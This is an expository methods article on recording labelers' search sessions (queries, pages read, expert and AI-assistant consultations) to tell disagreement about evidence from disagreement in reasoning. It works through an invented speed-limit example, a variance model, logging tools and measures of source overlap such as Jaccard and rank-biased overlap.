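# Recording labelers' sources to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement in reasoning

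## Why two people who research the same question give different answers

A researched label is a judgment that a person (the labeler) gives on an item, such as a political claim, a news article or a question of fact, after searching for outside information, reading it and perhaps asking an expert. Such labels take far longer than judgments at a glance. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the San Francisco nonprofit Ought, estimates that one label could take five hours. When labels take that long, a study can collect only a few per item, and if two of them differ, the people running it need to know whether the labelers found different evidence or read the same evidence differently.

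In an invented example, four labelers search the web separately and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely this claim is to be true: "The 30 km/h speed limit that the town of Harlow Bay introduced in 2016 reduced injuries to cyclists." Ines opens the town's press release and a newspaper story, which both report a third fewer injuries after the limit came in. She answers 74. Marek opens a university evaluation, which reports that injuries fell almost as much in neighboring towns that kept their old limits. He answers 46. If they had swapped pages, Ines might well have given the lower number.

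Ruth and Tomas both open the university evaluation and the same table of police figures. The evaluation estimates a small drop, with a margin of error that includes no drop at all. Ruth takes this as weak support and answers 55. Tomas thinks "reduced" means a clear effect and answers 33. More searching would do little to bring their answers closer. Any of the four might also give a somewhat different number a month later, from the same pages, for no identifiable reason.

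Real labelers sometimes reach the same verdict using different documents, and sometimes reach opposite verdicts despite sharing a document. For *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues asked people to check medical claims from tweets against PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. Two experienced annotators gave the same verdict on every claim in a trial batch of ten. Yet on the claims they both called supported, the overlap between their documents averaged only 0.29 (the number of shared documents divided by the number that either person used). The researchers also gave ten claims to nine lay people and ten people with a biomedical background. In 27 pairs of lay answers and 17 pairs of expert answers, one person called a claim supported and the other called it refuted, though both cited at least one of the same documents. Wührl and colleagues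 suspect that it takes expertise to interpret such documents correctly, but carelessness would look the same in these figures.

### Why the cause matters

Ines and Marek need more evidence. A longer session might have led Ines to the university evaluation, and pooling their sources would have given it to her. Ruth and Tomas need an instruction that states how large and how certain a drop has to be to count as "reduced". If the people running the study think both readings are reasonable, they can keep both answers rather than average them to 44, a view neither labeler holds. When labelers' answers only vary from day to day, collecting more labels helps because averaging reduces that variation.

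Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested remedies that fit the cause of a problem and remedies that did not. Crowd workers rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity, and each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range meant the worker found the item ambiguous, and ranges that overlapped less than chance would predict meant workers disagreed. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context, such as the comment to which a reply responded, cut ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines that other workers wrote after discussing their differences cut disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. But adding context to every item raised disagreement slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%. Each tenth contains only five items, and extreme items tend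 to look less extreme when measured again, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the effects is still believable enough, and it suggests that extra material can help each person decide without bringing the group closer to agreement.

Researchers cannot tell from the usual agreement statistics which remedy a study needs. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines three people's emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three barely agreed with the others over the whole text, with scores of about 0.08, where 1 is full agreement. The scores rose roughly fivefold when the researchers compared only the 184 passages that this person had labeled, so much of the apparent disagreement came from passages left blank. Öhman and colleagues call the patterns they found "signatures"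 rather than causes, because an observational record does not establish why any one disagreement occurred. The same caution applies to a log of web pages.

*Bias, Information, Noise* proposes a model that makes a similar distinction for forecasting tournaments the US intelligence community sponsored. Training and teamwork had made forecasters more accurate, and the model separates gains due to less bias or noise from gains due to extracting more valid information.

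### The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments

One proposal to record labelers' searches came out of a project that had disappointed the people who ran it. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to use a person's quick guesses to predict what that person would conclude after thought and research. Guesses are quick to collect, so if a model could learn when a guess is a good stand-in for the considered answer, many guesses and a few slow judgments might replace many slow judgments. The researchers, from Oxford and Ought, were also motivated by AI safety. They thought that building AI to imitate human decisions was promising only if the system imitated people's considered judgments.

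Volunteers saw a statement by an American politician or journalist and had 30 seconds to enter a probability that it was true. They then had 90 seconds to revise the number and another 360 to give a final answer, with a search engine built into the page. The verdicts of professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact served as the truth. This part of the dataset contains 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 statements. In a companion task, volunteers made back-of-the-envelope estimates and could not search.

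Final answers were better than first guesses, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The researchers could also hardly distinguish differences between people from noise. In the estimation task, they ranked people by their accuracy on half of the answers and checked the ranking on the other half. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. On the political statements, the best predictions came from a method that ignored who was answering. Its mean squared error was 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always guessing 50%. There was little data for comparing people, since the median person judged five statements and only about two people judged each statement.

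Evans and colleagues suggested collecting more answers per person, adding practice questions, choosing less ambiguous questions and asking for something richer than a probability. In their conclusion, they also said a future study could record the steps people take, for instance by having them spell out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. Logging addresses a problem that the other suggestions don't. Someone who finds a good page for one statement and a poor one for the next will look erratic in a dataset that holds only names and numbers, even if their judgment is steady.

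The team did not go on to run such a study. In July 2018 Ought (2018) reported that the project had taken a lot of work, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for "relatively little scientific gain". It put further work on hold until it could use data from Factored Cognition, its project on splitting hard questions into small pieces for separate people to answer. Ought lists the web app that collected the judgments as discontinued. Ought (2023) announced that most of its staff had moved to Elicit, a company it had spun off, and that it expected to do very little for the next few years. The questions, answers and code are still public in the repository *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

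### A model of the disagreement

Suppose that many labelers could research the Harlow Bay claim many times over. The average of all their labels is the item value. It need not be the truth, because a whole pool of labelers can be wrong together. Any single label departs from it in four ways:

label = item value + evidence effect + labeler effect + interaction + noise

Ines's 74 might break down as 50 + 14 + 6 + 1 + 3. The item value is 50. Her sources favored the claim, which adds 14 points, and she tends to give claims like this one the benefit of the doubt, which adds 6. Press releases sway her slightly more than they sway other people, which adds 1, and the last 3 are chance. Nobody can observe these parts in a single label, but a study can estimate how much each varies over many labels. The table gives the four variances, with invented values that all later worked examples use. An evidence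 set is the set of sources a labeler consulted in one research session, meaning one person's search and judgment on one item.

| Component | Where the variance comes from | Invented value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence component, V_E | Which evidence set the labeler found, averaged over labelers | 160 | 40% |
| Reasoning component, V_R | Differences between labelers that remain, on average, when all see the same evidence | 120 | 30% |
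| Interaction, V_ER | The same evidence moving different labelers differently | 40 | 10% |
| Residual noise, V_N | Two judgments by the same labeler on the same evidence | 80 | 20% |
| Total | | 400 | 100% |

We measure disagreement throughout as half the mean squared difference between two labels on the same item. Both labels share the item value, so it cancels. The squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity with variance V averages 2V, so half of it averages V. For two labelers who search separately, the four variances add up to 160 + 120 + 40 + 80 = 400, which gives a typical gap of √800, or about 28 points, the gap between Ines and Marek. If two labelers have the same evidence set, the evidence effect also cancels, leaving 120 + 40 + 80 = 240 and a typical gap of about 22 points, like the one between Ruth and Tomas. The measure is informative only when averaged over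 many pairs.

The simple sum holds only if the evidence a labeler finds is unrelated to who the labeler is, which may not be true when labelers do their own searches. For example, a person who doubts a claim may type queries that turn up refutations. The evidence effect and the labeler effect are then correlated, and the total variance includes an extra term, twice their covariance, that belongs to neither effect alone. Giving labelers evidence that someone else collected removes this correlation.

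These numbers illustrate the difficulty of the 2018 study. Someone who knows who gave each label, but not what that person read, has to count V_E, V_ER and V_N together as noise, for a total of 280, compared with 120 for the labelers themselves. Only 80 of the 280 comes from a person giving different labels after reading the same pages.

Giving labelers the same evidence can increase their agreement but make their average label less reliable. If four people search separately, the variance of their average around the item value is 400 / 4 = 100. If all four instead use the evidence set that one of them found, their disagreement falls from 400 to 240, but the variance of their average rises to 160 + 240 / 4 = 220, because they share any imbalance in that one search and averaging cannot remove it. Pooling the results of several searches reduces the evidence component itself.

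Many studies report an intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of rating variance that comes from differences between items rather than between raters of the same item. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. When a different random set of raters judges each item, as is common with researched labels, *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* uses the simplest model, in which a rating is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect and an error. The error includes all four components above. If the item values in a study have a variance of 600, its ICC is 600 / (600 + 400) = 0.60. Swapping the values of V_E and V_R would not change the ICC, although the study would need different remedies. A more varied set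 of items, with a variance of 1,200, would raise the ICC to 0.75 even if the labelers disagreed exactly as much as before. When the same raters judge every item, the ICC can measure either consistency, which ignores constant differences between raters, or absolute agreement, which counts them. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both when such differences exist.

Parts of the model also appear in research on judges. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call it level noise when some judges are harsher than others overall, and pattern noise when a harsh judge is lenient toward, say, white-collar defendants. Occasion noise covers influences such as the day's weather. On a single item, a labeler's general severity can't be distinguished from a leaning particular to that item, so V_R contains both, and V_N corresponds to occasion noise. The scheme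 compares judges who decide the same case and has no evidence component. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to test questions for AI systems and found that noise in the labels could shift estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. Their labelers judged short everyday statements that required no research. When labelers do research, differences in what they find add to the disagreement.

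The invented shares are plausible compared with real ones. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators, again without doing research, rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance, annotators' particular reactions to particular items for 22.9%, residual noise for 32.6% and the items themselves for only 7.3%. Those percentages reflect the three annotators as much as the task. Leaving out either of two of them changed which language model ranked first.

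A split into V_E, V_R, V_ER and V_N likewise holds only for a given pool of labelers, time limit and search tool. In the 2018 study, a labeler could find very little in the first 30 seconds, so the evidence component must have been close to zero then and could grow over the following minutes. Wührl and colleagues limited everyone to one database, gave their in-house annotators a first query and told them to go through its top five results, which pushes people toward the same documents. Even so, the overlap differed between pools. Two lay people who both judged a claim supported had a document in common 48% of the time, compared with 33% for two people with biomedical training.

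## What to record during a research session, and with which tools

Wührl and colleagues calculated their overlap figures from the documents that people cited for a verdict. People usually look at more than they cite, and a page they rejected can explain a label as well as one they accepted. Researchers who want to know why labels differ need to record the evidence path, which is the labeler's queries, the results, the pages they looked at and any people they asked, in order. They can derive the evidence set from this record later, but they can't recover the path from citations alone.

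### Shown, opened, read and relied on

A source counts as shown if it appeared on the labeler's screen, for instance in a list of search results. It counts as opened if the labeler clicked through to it, as read if they spent enough time on it to take in the relevant part, and as relied on if they give it as a reason for the label.

The search results people see can differ in quality from the pages they open. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) built a search page that logged clicks and asked 200 people to check one misleading news article each. They measured the quality of results with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate the credibility of news sites from 0 to 100. Among people who received no search tips, the results shown averaged 90.4 and the pages opened averaged 86.2. The researchers did not test this gap, and only about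 two-thirds of the opened pages had a score, so it may be chance. Still, a log of search results alone would have slightly overstated the quality of the pages these people opened.

A sensible rule is to count a source in the evidence set if the labeler read it. The people running the study should fix the threshold for reading in advance, say 15 seconds in the active tab, and keep the other levels in the log so that they can repeat the analysis with a looser or stricter rule. Unopened search results still matter a little, because a title such as "Study finds no effect of speed limit" states the main finding.

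### The log, field by field

Before the first query, the labeler records a first guess on the same scale as the final label and notes what they already know. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants first stated whether they had seen a news story before, then rated it real or fake and set a confidence slider. Prior knowledge belongs in the log because it can be evidence from an earlier search. For example, someone who read the Harlow Bay evaluation last year can draw on it without opening anything during the session. Writing down a guess may make people less willing to change it, so cautious researchers ask only a random half of the labelers for one and check whether their final labels differ from the rest.

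The session log should record the exact wording and time of every query. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020), 100 crowd workers judged eight statements each, using a search engine inside the task. They typed 2,095 queries, or about 2.6 per judgment, so a log of only the last query for each judgment would have missed more than half of them.

For each query, the log should keep the results in order, with their titles, the short extracts below them and any AI-written summary above them. Order matters because people favor the top results. About 40% of the workers in that study chose the first result as their evidence, while 14% looked as far as the fourth page. Two labelers who get the same ten pages in a different order may well read different ones.

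For each web page, the log needs the address, when the labeler opened and closed the page, and how long its tab was in front. Without that last figure, a tab left open in the background looks like careful reading. It also helps to record how far the labeler scrolled, especially in a long report whose key table is on page 40.

Labelers should highlight a decisive passage when they come to it. Roitero and colleagues asked workers to submit a link and a written reason of at least 15 words with each judgment. In 54% of cases, the reason contained text copied from the linked page. Those workers had evidently found the passage, but they may have looked for it after making up their minds. A highlight made during reading is better evidence that the passage influenced the judgment, though it isn't proof.

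Dismissed sources are easy to forget, and they can change the diagnosis of a disagreement. Suppose a labeler opens the university evaluation, decides it is out of date and doesn't cite it, while Marek relies on it. Comparing their citations would suggest that they found different evidence, when they actually judged the same evidence differently. A short list of reasons for dismissing a source is enough: irrelevant, untrustworthy, out of date, a repeat of another source, or impossible to access.

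A slider that stays on screen lets labelers update their estimate after each source. The 2018 study by Evans and colleagues collected estimates at three fixed times, which can show that an answer changed but not which page changed it. Even with a slider, how much a source changes the estimate depends on what the labeler has already read. For example, a second report of the same figure will usually change it less than the first.

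The last field to record is the labeler's reason for stopping. The workers in Roitero and colleagues' study typed an average of 3.5 queries for their first statement and 2.3 for their eighth, but the quality of their judgments didn't fall. The researchers mention fatigue, boredom and learning as possible explanations, and query counts can't distinguish between them. It could help to end the session with one question, asking whether the labeler found a clear answer, saw the same sources again, ran out of time or gave up.

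A log of Ines's session on the Harlow Bay claim might look like this:

| Time | Event | Detail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | First guess | Knows the town, has not heard of the speed limit | 60 |
| 0:35 | Query | harlow bay 30 km/h cyclist injuries | |
| 0:36 | Results shown | Ten, including press release (1st), cycling forum (2nd), newspaper story (4th), university evaluation (7th) | |
| 0:50 | Source dismissed | Cycling forum, unopened: "anonymous posts" | |
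| 0:58 | Page opened | Press release, 75 seconds in front | |
| 2:05 | Passage marked | "Injuries to cyclists fell by a third" | 72 |
| 2:20 | Page opened | Newspaper story, 50 seconds in front; quotes the press release | |
| 3:10 | Estimate changed | After the newspaper story | 74 |
| 3:15 | Query | harlow bay cyclist injuries fell by a third | |
| 3:16 | Results shown | Ten, mostly copies of the press release; no university evaluation | |
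| 3:40 | Stopped | "Two sources agree" | 74 |

The university evaluation was on Ines's first page of results, but she did not open it. Her second query reused the wording of the press release and returned mostly copies of it. Her two sources agree because one quotes the other. If she had only pasted two links at the end, it would look as if she had found two independent reports and never come across the evaluation.

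### When the source is an expert

Nobody can reopen a conversation with an expert later, so the labeler should log the expert's name or role, their field, the date, the exact question, the full answer and anything else the labeler told them. A written exchange provides most of this automatically. For a phone call, the labeler needs permission to record or has to write down the question before dialing.

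The wording of the question can lead the expert. Suppose a fifth labeler, Petra, asks a traffic engineer, "The new limit cut cycling injuries in Harlow Bay by a third, didn't it?" The engineer may agree out of politeness or because they have no reason to doubt the figure in the question. Asking "What happened to cycling injuries in Harlow Bay after 2016, and what do you think explains it?" leaves more room for a different answer. Two people who don't know Petra's final label can later rate the question as neutral or leading. If it was leading, the expert's answer partly reflects Petra's own view, so the analysis should not treat the answer as evidence that she simply found.

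Petra should also ask what the answer is based on. An engineer who has read the university evaluation may be repeating the evidence Marek found, while one who counted cyclists at the town's junctions has new evidence.

### When the source is an AI assistant

Labelers may use AI assistants whether or not a study provides one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. These 44 mostly inferred it from writing style and unusually fast answers, which are weak signs, and only nine reported that workers had volunteered the information. The paper also cites a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admit to using such models for open-ended questions. These figures cover free-text tasks in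 general, and the rate for researched labels could be higher or lower. Since researchers can't reliably detect AI use afterward, a study that permits it would do better to put an assistant inside the task and log the whole conversation.

The entry should contain every prompt and answer, the links in each answer, the product and model version, the date and whether the assistant could search the web. Recording the prompt and version number without the answer is not enough, because two labelers who type the same words into the same assistant can get contradictory answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) sampled repeatedly from the same model to get both a correct and an incorrect answer to each of six factual questions.

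Yazan and colleagues gave these questions to 199 people, each of whom saw three correct and three incorrect answers from a chatbot and could check them anywhere on the web. The study also varied the chatbot's tone. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with a friendly, emoji-using chatbot more often than with a neutral one. A log that summarizes the answer would omit the tone that influenced them.

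Pages that an assistant cites need a separate status, "cited by AI", until the labeler opens them. Otherwise, researchers would include many pages in the evidence set that labelers never read. In this experiment, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited came from chatbot links. None of the participants in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), who used both web search and a chatbot, asked the chatbot for its sources.

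Whether people check an assistant's answer seems to depend far more on the person than on the question. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. In the researchers' statistical model, checking varied widely between participants and hardly at all between questions, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. These results are a real example of the correlation between labeler and evidence that complicates the model of disagreement.

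The log should also record whether the labeler asked the assistant for sources or for a verdict. A labeler who enters "Find evaluations of the Harlow Bay speed limit" is asking for a search, while one who enters "Did the speed limit reduce injuries?" is also asking the assistant to weigh the evidence. A labeler who copies the answer to the second question has let the assistant do part of the reasoning. Two labelers who do this may agree only because the same model judged the item for both.

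### What each tool misses

The easiest method is to ask people for links to their sources. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people for the keywords of their final, successful search, a link to the best evidence they found, and links to anything else that was particularly helpful. They also asked whether people trusted the source of the best evidence, which software can't observe. This method doesn't capture earlier queries, results people skipped or pages they rejected. It also depends on people remembering what they did and being willing to report it.

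A search engine built into the task records queries and results, so labelers don't have to remember them. Crowd_Frame, software presented by Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2022), lets researchers set up a labeling task with its own search box. The labeler types a query, receives results from a provider such as Bing or PubMed and selects one as evidence. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), the software can log each query, the addresses it returned, the selected result, mouse movements, scrolling, highlighted text, pasted text, and when the task window loses and regains focus. Researchers can also remove sites from the results. Roitero and colleagues removed PolitiFact because they were using its verdicts as the correct answers. Workers could still find other fact-checkers, and chose Snopes more often than any other site.

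This logger covers only the task page, so when a labeler moves to another tab, it records when they left and returned but not what they did in between. It also depends on outside search services, which can shut down. One that Crowd_Frame used to produce dummy results for testing had closed by June 2025.

A browser extension can record a labeler's browsing across sites, but each extension has gaps. Yazan and colleagues built one that recorded the address of the active tab but nothing that happened inside it, and participants could delete addresses from the list. Aslett and colleagues' extension saved search results only from Google, and only if the person stayed on the results page for at least five seconds.

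One way to close these gaps is to confine the whole session to a special browser. In OpenAI's 2021 WebGPT project, people answered questions in a simplified text browser so that a language model could learn to imitate them. They could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and the browser recorded each action as a command. This captures nearly everything that happens in the browser, but people search differently with unfamiliar tools, or avoid them. Yazan and colleagues first linked their search button to a plain version of DuckDuckGo, which shows no AI summaries. Participants in the pilot ignored the button and went to Google, so the researchers switched to Google's results without summaries.

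Screen recording captures almost everything visible, including a chatbot in another window, but someone then has to turn hours of video into a list of events. The Glass Box project faced a similar problem when it captured intelligence analysts' work on a live mission, using custom software that collected data from many different programs. Earlier research had relied largely on analysts' own accounts of what they did. Hampson and Cowley (2005), who describe the project in *Instrumenting the Intelligence Analysis Process*, considered it key to choose the right data and to combine small actions into meaningful events. Volume is a problem even in short tasks. In a pilot of Crowd_Frame's logger, 46 workers generated 12,051 log entries, and the most common were mouse movements, scrolls and clicks.

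| | Pasted link | Search engine in the task | Browser extension | Closed browser | Screen recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Only those people report | All in the task | All on supported search engines | All | All, as video |
| Results shown | No | Yes | On supported search engines | Yes | Yes, as video |
| Pages opened | Only those people report | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions inside a page | No | No | Depends on the extension | Yes | Yes, as video |
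| Use of a phone or second computer | Only if people report it | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons for trusting, dismissing or stopping | If the study asks | If the study asks | If the study asks | If the study asks | If the study asks |

For ordinary web research, a browser extension that saves search results and pages, plus a few questions in the task, covers most of the fields. A search box in the task is better when labelers can answer from a single database or when the researchers need to exclude certain sites from the results.

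### Saving pages as the labeler saw them

A list of web addresses loses value quickly because pages disappear. Elsweiler and colleagues revisited 17 false or misleading articles from Aslett and colleagues' last experiment a little over two years after publication and found that nine were no longer on the web. They recovered these nine from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

The researchers could not recover the original search results. When they had a language model write new queries about the same articles, the first results averaged between 94 and 95 on NewsGuard's scale, compared with 87 in the original experiment for people who recognized the article as false and 83 for people who believed it. The new queries differed from the old ones, but the researchers think the web had also changed, with publishers removing false articles and search engines ranking poor ones lower. They had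 already discarded every result published after the original article, so filtering by date does not recover the results of an old search.

Facts change too. Yazan and colleagues asked participants which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment and Guyana soon afterward, so a reviewer who followed the participants' links later could have marked a correct answer wrong.

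The safest way to copy a page is to save it from the labeler's own browser as they view it. This copy includes the page's text and code, a screenshot, the address, the time, and the page of search results that led there. Crowd_Frame can download search results automatically, but a server that fetches a page separately may receive a different version, for example because it is in another country or not logged in. Researchers can also use good copies to assemble a dossier, a saved set of evidence that another labeler can use to make a judgment.

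### Aslett and colleagues' record of searches

Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching online helps people recognize false news. Each day they picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites and sent them to survey participants, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the study treated their most common verdict as correct. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and searching had the strongest effect on articles they disagreed about.

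In the first experiment, the researchers asked a random half of the participants to search before rating an article. Searching raised the probability of rating a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points. In the second, people rated an article, searched and rated it again, and the increase was 7.1 points. Of those who had first correctly called the article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to true, whereas 5.8% switched the other way. The third experiment repeated this with the same articles months later, when more fact-checks should have been available, and the increase was 6.6 points. The fourth used only articles about COVID-19, and the increase was 6.7 points.

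The first two experiments also give mixed evidence on whether a first rating anchors people's later judgment. With true articles, searching raised correct ratings by 7.2 points when people had not yet rated the article, but by only 2.1 points when they had. There was no such drop with false articles.

Experiment five added the browser record. The researchers recruited 1,677 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked both groups to install a browser extension. One group had to search on Google before rating each article, and the extension recorded the addresses they visited and the top ten Google results. It captured this data for roughly three-quarters of the group's ratings of false articles, and many more people dropped out of this group than out of the other. Across 17 false or misleading articles, searching raised the probability of believing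 them by 10.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect the effect was larger than before because they could check that people had searched.

They then divided the searchers' ratings by the quality of the search results. When at least a tenth of the links came from sites that NewsGuard scored below 60, belief in the false article was clearly higher than in the group that did not search, by 0.29 standard deviations. When every link came from a site scoring above 85, the difference was only 0.01. Those two sets cover about 42% of the searchers' ratings. When they divided all the ratings into quarters by average quality, belief was higher in the two lower quarters, with no detectable change in the two upper ones.

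The saved queries suggest how people came to see poor results. About 9% of queries were the exact headline or address of the false article. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of those sites were the original article itself, but a gap remained when the researchers excluded it (57% against 18%). One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while queries with "famine" but without "engineered" before it returned none. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search for a headline or address.

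That last finding is also why the link between poor results and belief does not prove that the results caused the belief. The researchers randomly assigned who had to search, but not who saw which results, which depended partly on what people typed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people are trusting and believe 40% of false articles without searching, while the other half believe 20%. The group that does not search will average 30%. Suppose also that searching adds 10 points for everyone, whatever results they see, and that trusting people paste headlines and so get all the poor results. Searchers with poor results will believe 50% of the articles, 20 points more than the group that did not search. Searchers with good results will believe 30%, the same as that group. Searching would seem to increase belief only among people with poor results, even though the quality of the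 results made no difference.

Aslett and colleagues compared people who rated the same articles and adjusted for age, education, income, gender and whether an article suited the person's politics. Those adjustments make the invented case less likely but can't rule it out, since people also differ in digital literacy and in how readily they believe things. The researchers say this part of the analysis does not establish cause. It is still plausible that poor search results mislead people. Unless uneven drop-out distorted the randomized comparison, it shows that being told to search increased belief overall.

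To test how search results affect verdicts, researchers have to vary the results independently of the person. Elsweiler and colleagues came close by randomly giving people different search tips, such as to use their own words or to read all the results before writing a query. The tips hardly changed what people saw. Average scores ranged only from 90.3 to 91.9 across the five groups, so the experiment could not show whether better results lead to better verdicts. Randomly assigning the pages would be a much stronger test.

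## Measuring how much evidence two labelers had in common

Researchers can use logs of what each labeler read to calculate how much two labelers' evidence overlaps. The result depends on the formula and, often more, on what counts as the same source.

Suppose two more labelers, Lena and Omar, research the Harlow Bay claim. Lena opens pages 1 to 5 and Omar opens pages 3 to 6. The table shows how long each page was in front.

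| Page | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The town's press release | 60 s | |
| 2. News agency story in a national paper | 30 s | |
| 3. University evaluation | 150 s | 40 s |
| 4. Police figures | 30 s | 40 s |
| 5. Council minutes | 30 s | 20 s |
| 6. News agency story in a local paper | | 100 s |
| Total | 300 s | 200 s |

### Formulas for overlap

The most common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that both labelers used by the number that at least one of them used:

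J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two evidence sets, A ∩ B holds the sources they have in common, A ∪ B holds all the distinct sources, and the bars mean "number of". Lena and Omar have three of six pages in common, so J = 3/6 = 0.5. The index works for sets of any size, which makes it a good general description, but it drops when one labeler reads more than the other. If Omar had opened only pages 3 and 4, Lena would have seen everything he saw, yet J would be 2/5 = 0.4. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) therefore also reports containment, which divides the number of common sources by the size of the smaller set and would be 2/2 = 1 in this case.

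When both sets contain n sources, the shared fraction is easier to interpret:

s = |A ∩ B| / n

Two labelers who each open five pages, three of them the same, have a shared fraction of 3/5 = 0.6 and a Jaccard index of 3/7 = 0.43. For sets of equal size, the formula s = 2J / (1 + J) converts a published Jaccard index J to a shared fraction s. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeated the same searches through YouTube's interface for programmers. After three months, the Jaccard index between the old and new results had fallen to about 0.3, which means that the two sets still had about 46% of their videos in common.

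In the variance model, if each page adds an independent random amount to the evidence effect and all pages count equally, the correlation between two labelers' evidence effects is exactly the shared fraction, s. This makes s the right measure for a regression of disagreement on overlap. For sets of different sizes, the correlation is instead the cosine overlap, |A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|), which is 3/√20 = 0.67 for Lena and Omar. Real pages often repeat each other, which breaks the assumption of independence.

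None of these formulas takes account of order. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, compares ranked lists, such as two pages of search results. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d results that the lists have in common, written a_d, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × (a₁ + p·a₂ + p²·a₃ + …)

The factor p can stand for the probability that a reader goes on to the next result. With p = 0.9, the reader looks at ten results on average. Suppose two lists contain the same three pages, with the first and third swapped. Their Jaccard index is 1, and the values of a_d are 0, 1/2 and 1. If agreement stays at 1 beyond the end of the lists, RBO is 0.855 with p = 0.9 and 0.375 with p = 0.5. An RBO figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives p.

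Set and rank measures can diverge. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) collected news results five times, three hours apart. Both measures were close to 0.5 from one collection to the next. Between the first and the last, the Jaccard index averaged 0.469 and RBO 0.286, which suggests that the top results had changed more than the set as a whole. RBO is suitable for comparing what two labelers were shown. The order usually matters less for the pages they went on to read, so a set measure is enough.

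### Weighting by reading time or reliance

Lena spent half of her session on the university evaluation and Omar spent a fifth of his. A weighted Jaccard index takes this into account:

J_w = Σ min(w_A, w_B) / Σ max(w_A, w_B)

For each source, w_A and w_B are the two labelers' weights, and the sums run over all sources. Tannenbaum weights sources by their position in a list of citations, but reading time can be used in the same way. Shares of the session are better than seconds, which would make a slow reader and a fast reader look as if they read different things. For Lena and Omar, the smaller shares add up to 0.4 and the larger ones to 1.6, so J_w = 0.25, half the unweighted figure.

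Reading time is a rough guide, since some pages take long only because they are hard to follow. A study could instead ask labelers to divide 100 points among their sources according to how much they relied on each, but deciding how much to rely on a source is part of the judgment. Suppose Lena reads the evaluation, distrusts it and gives it no points, while Omar gives it 60. Their weighted overlap falls, so their disagreement appears to come from different evidence, even though they read the same page and reasoned differently about it. Reading time has a milder version of this problem, because people leave a page sooner if they distrust it. Stated reliance helps explain a single label, but to separate evidence from reasoning, researchers should base their main overlap figure on what people read, without weights, and use the weighted versions as a check.

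### What counts as the same source

Matching by web address is the easiest method to automate. Software should first remove tracking codes and merge the mobile and desktop versions of a page. It should also skip addresses with the status "cited by AI", some of which don't work. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 16.2% of the addresses cited by two AI research agents did not lead to a working page.

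Matching sources by website still recognizes an article that has moved to another section of the same site, but it also treats two unrelated Wikipedia articles as one source. Tannenbaum put 15 questions to four AI search services. The average Jaccard index between the pages they cited was 0.0079 when matched by address and 0.0265 when matched by website.

Matching pages by address also misses copies. Pages 2 and 6 in the example are reprints of one agency story. If they count as one source, Lena and Omar have four of five sources in common, and the Jaccard index rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

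| Measure | Matched by address | Reprints merged |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 3/6 = 0.50 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Containment | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Cosine overlap | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard index weighted by time | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The weighted index rises less because Lena spent only a tenth of her session on the story and Omar spent half.

Software can find close copies by comparing text. *On the Weakenesses of Correlation Measures used for Search Engines' Results* (2011) describes a method that breaks pages into "shingles", short runs of consecutive words, and compares these instead of the pages' addresses. This method won't catch a press release that a journalist has reworded, as in the newspaper story that Ines read. Someone has to trace such stories to their origin by hand, preferably without knowing which labels the readers gave.

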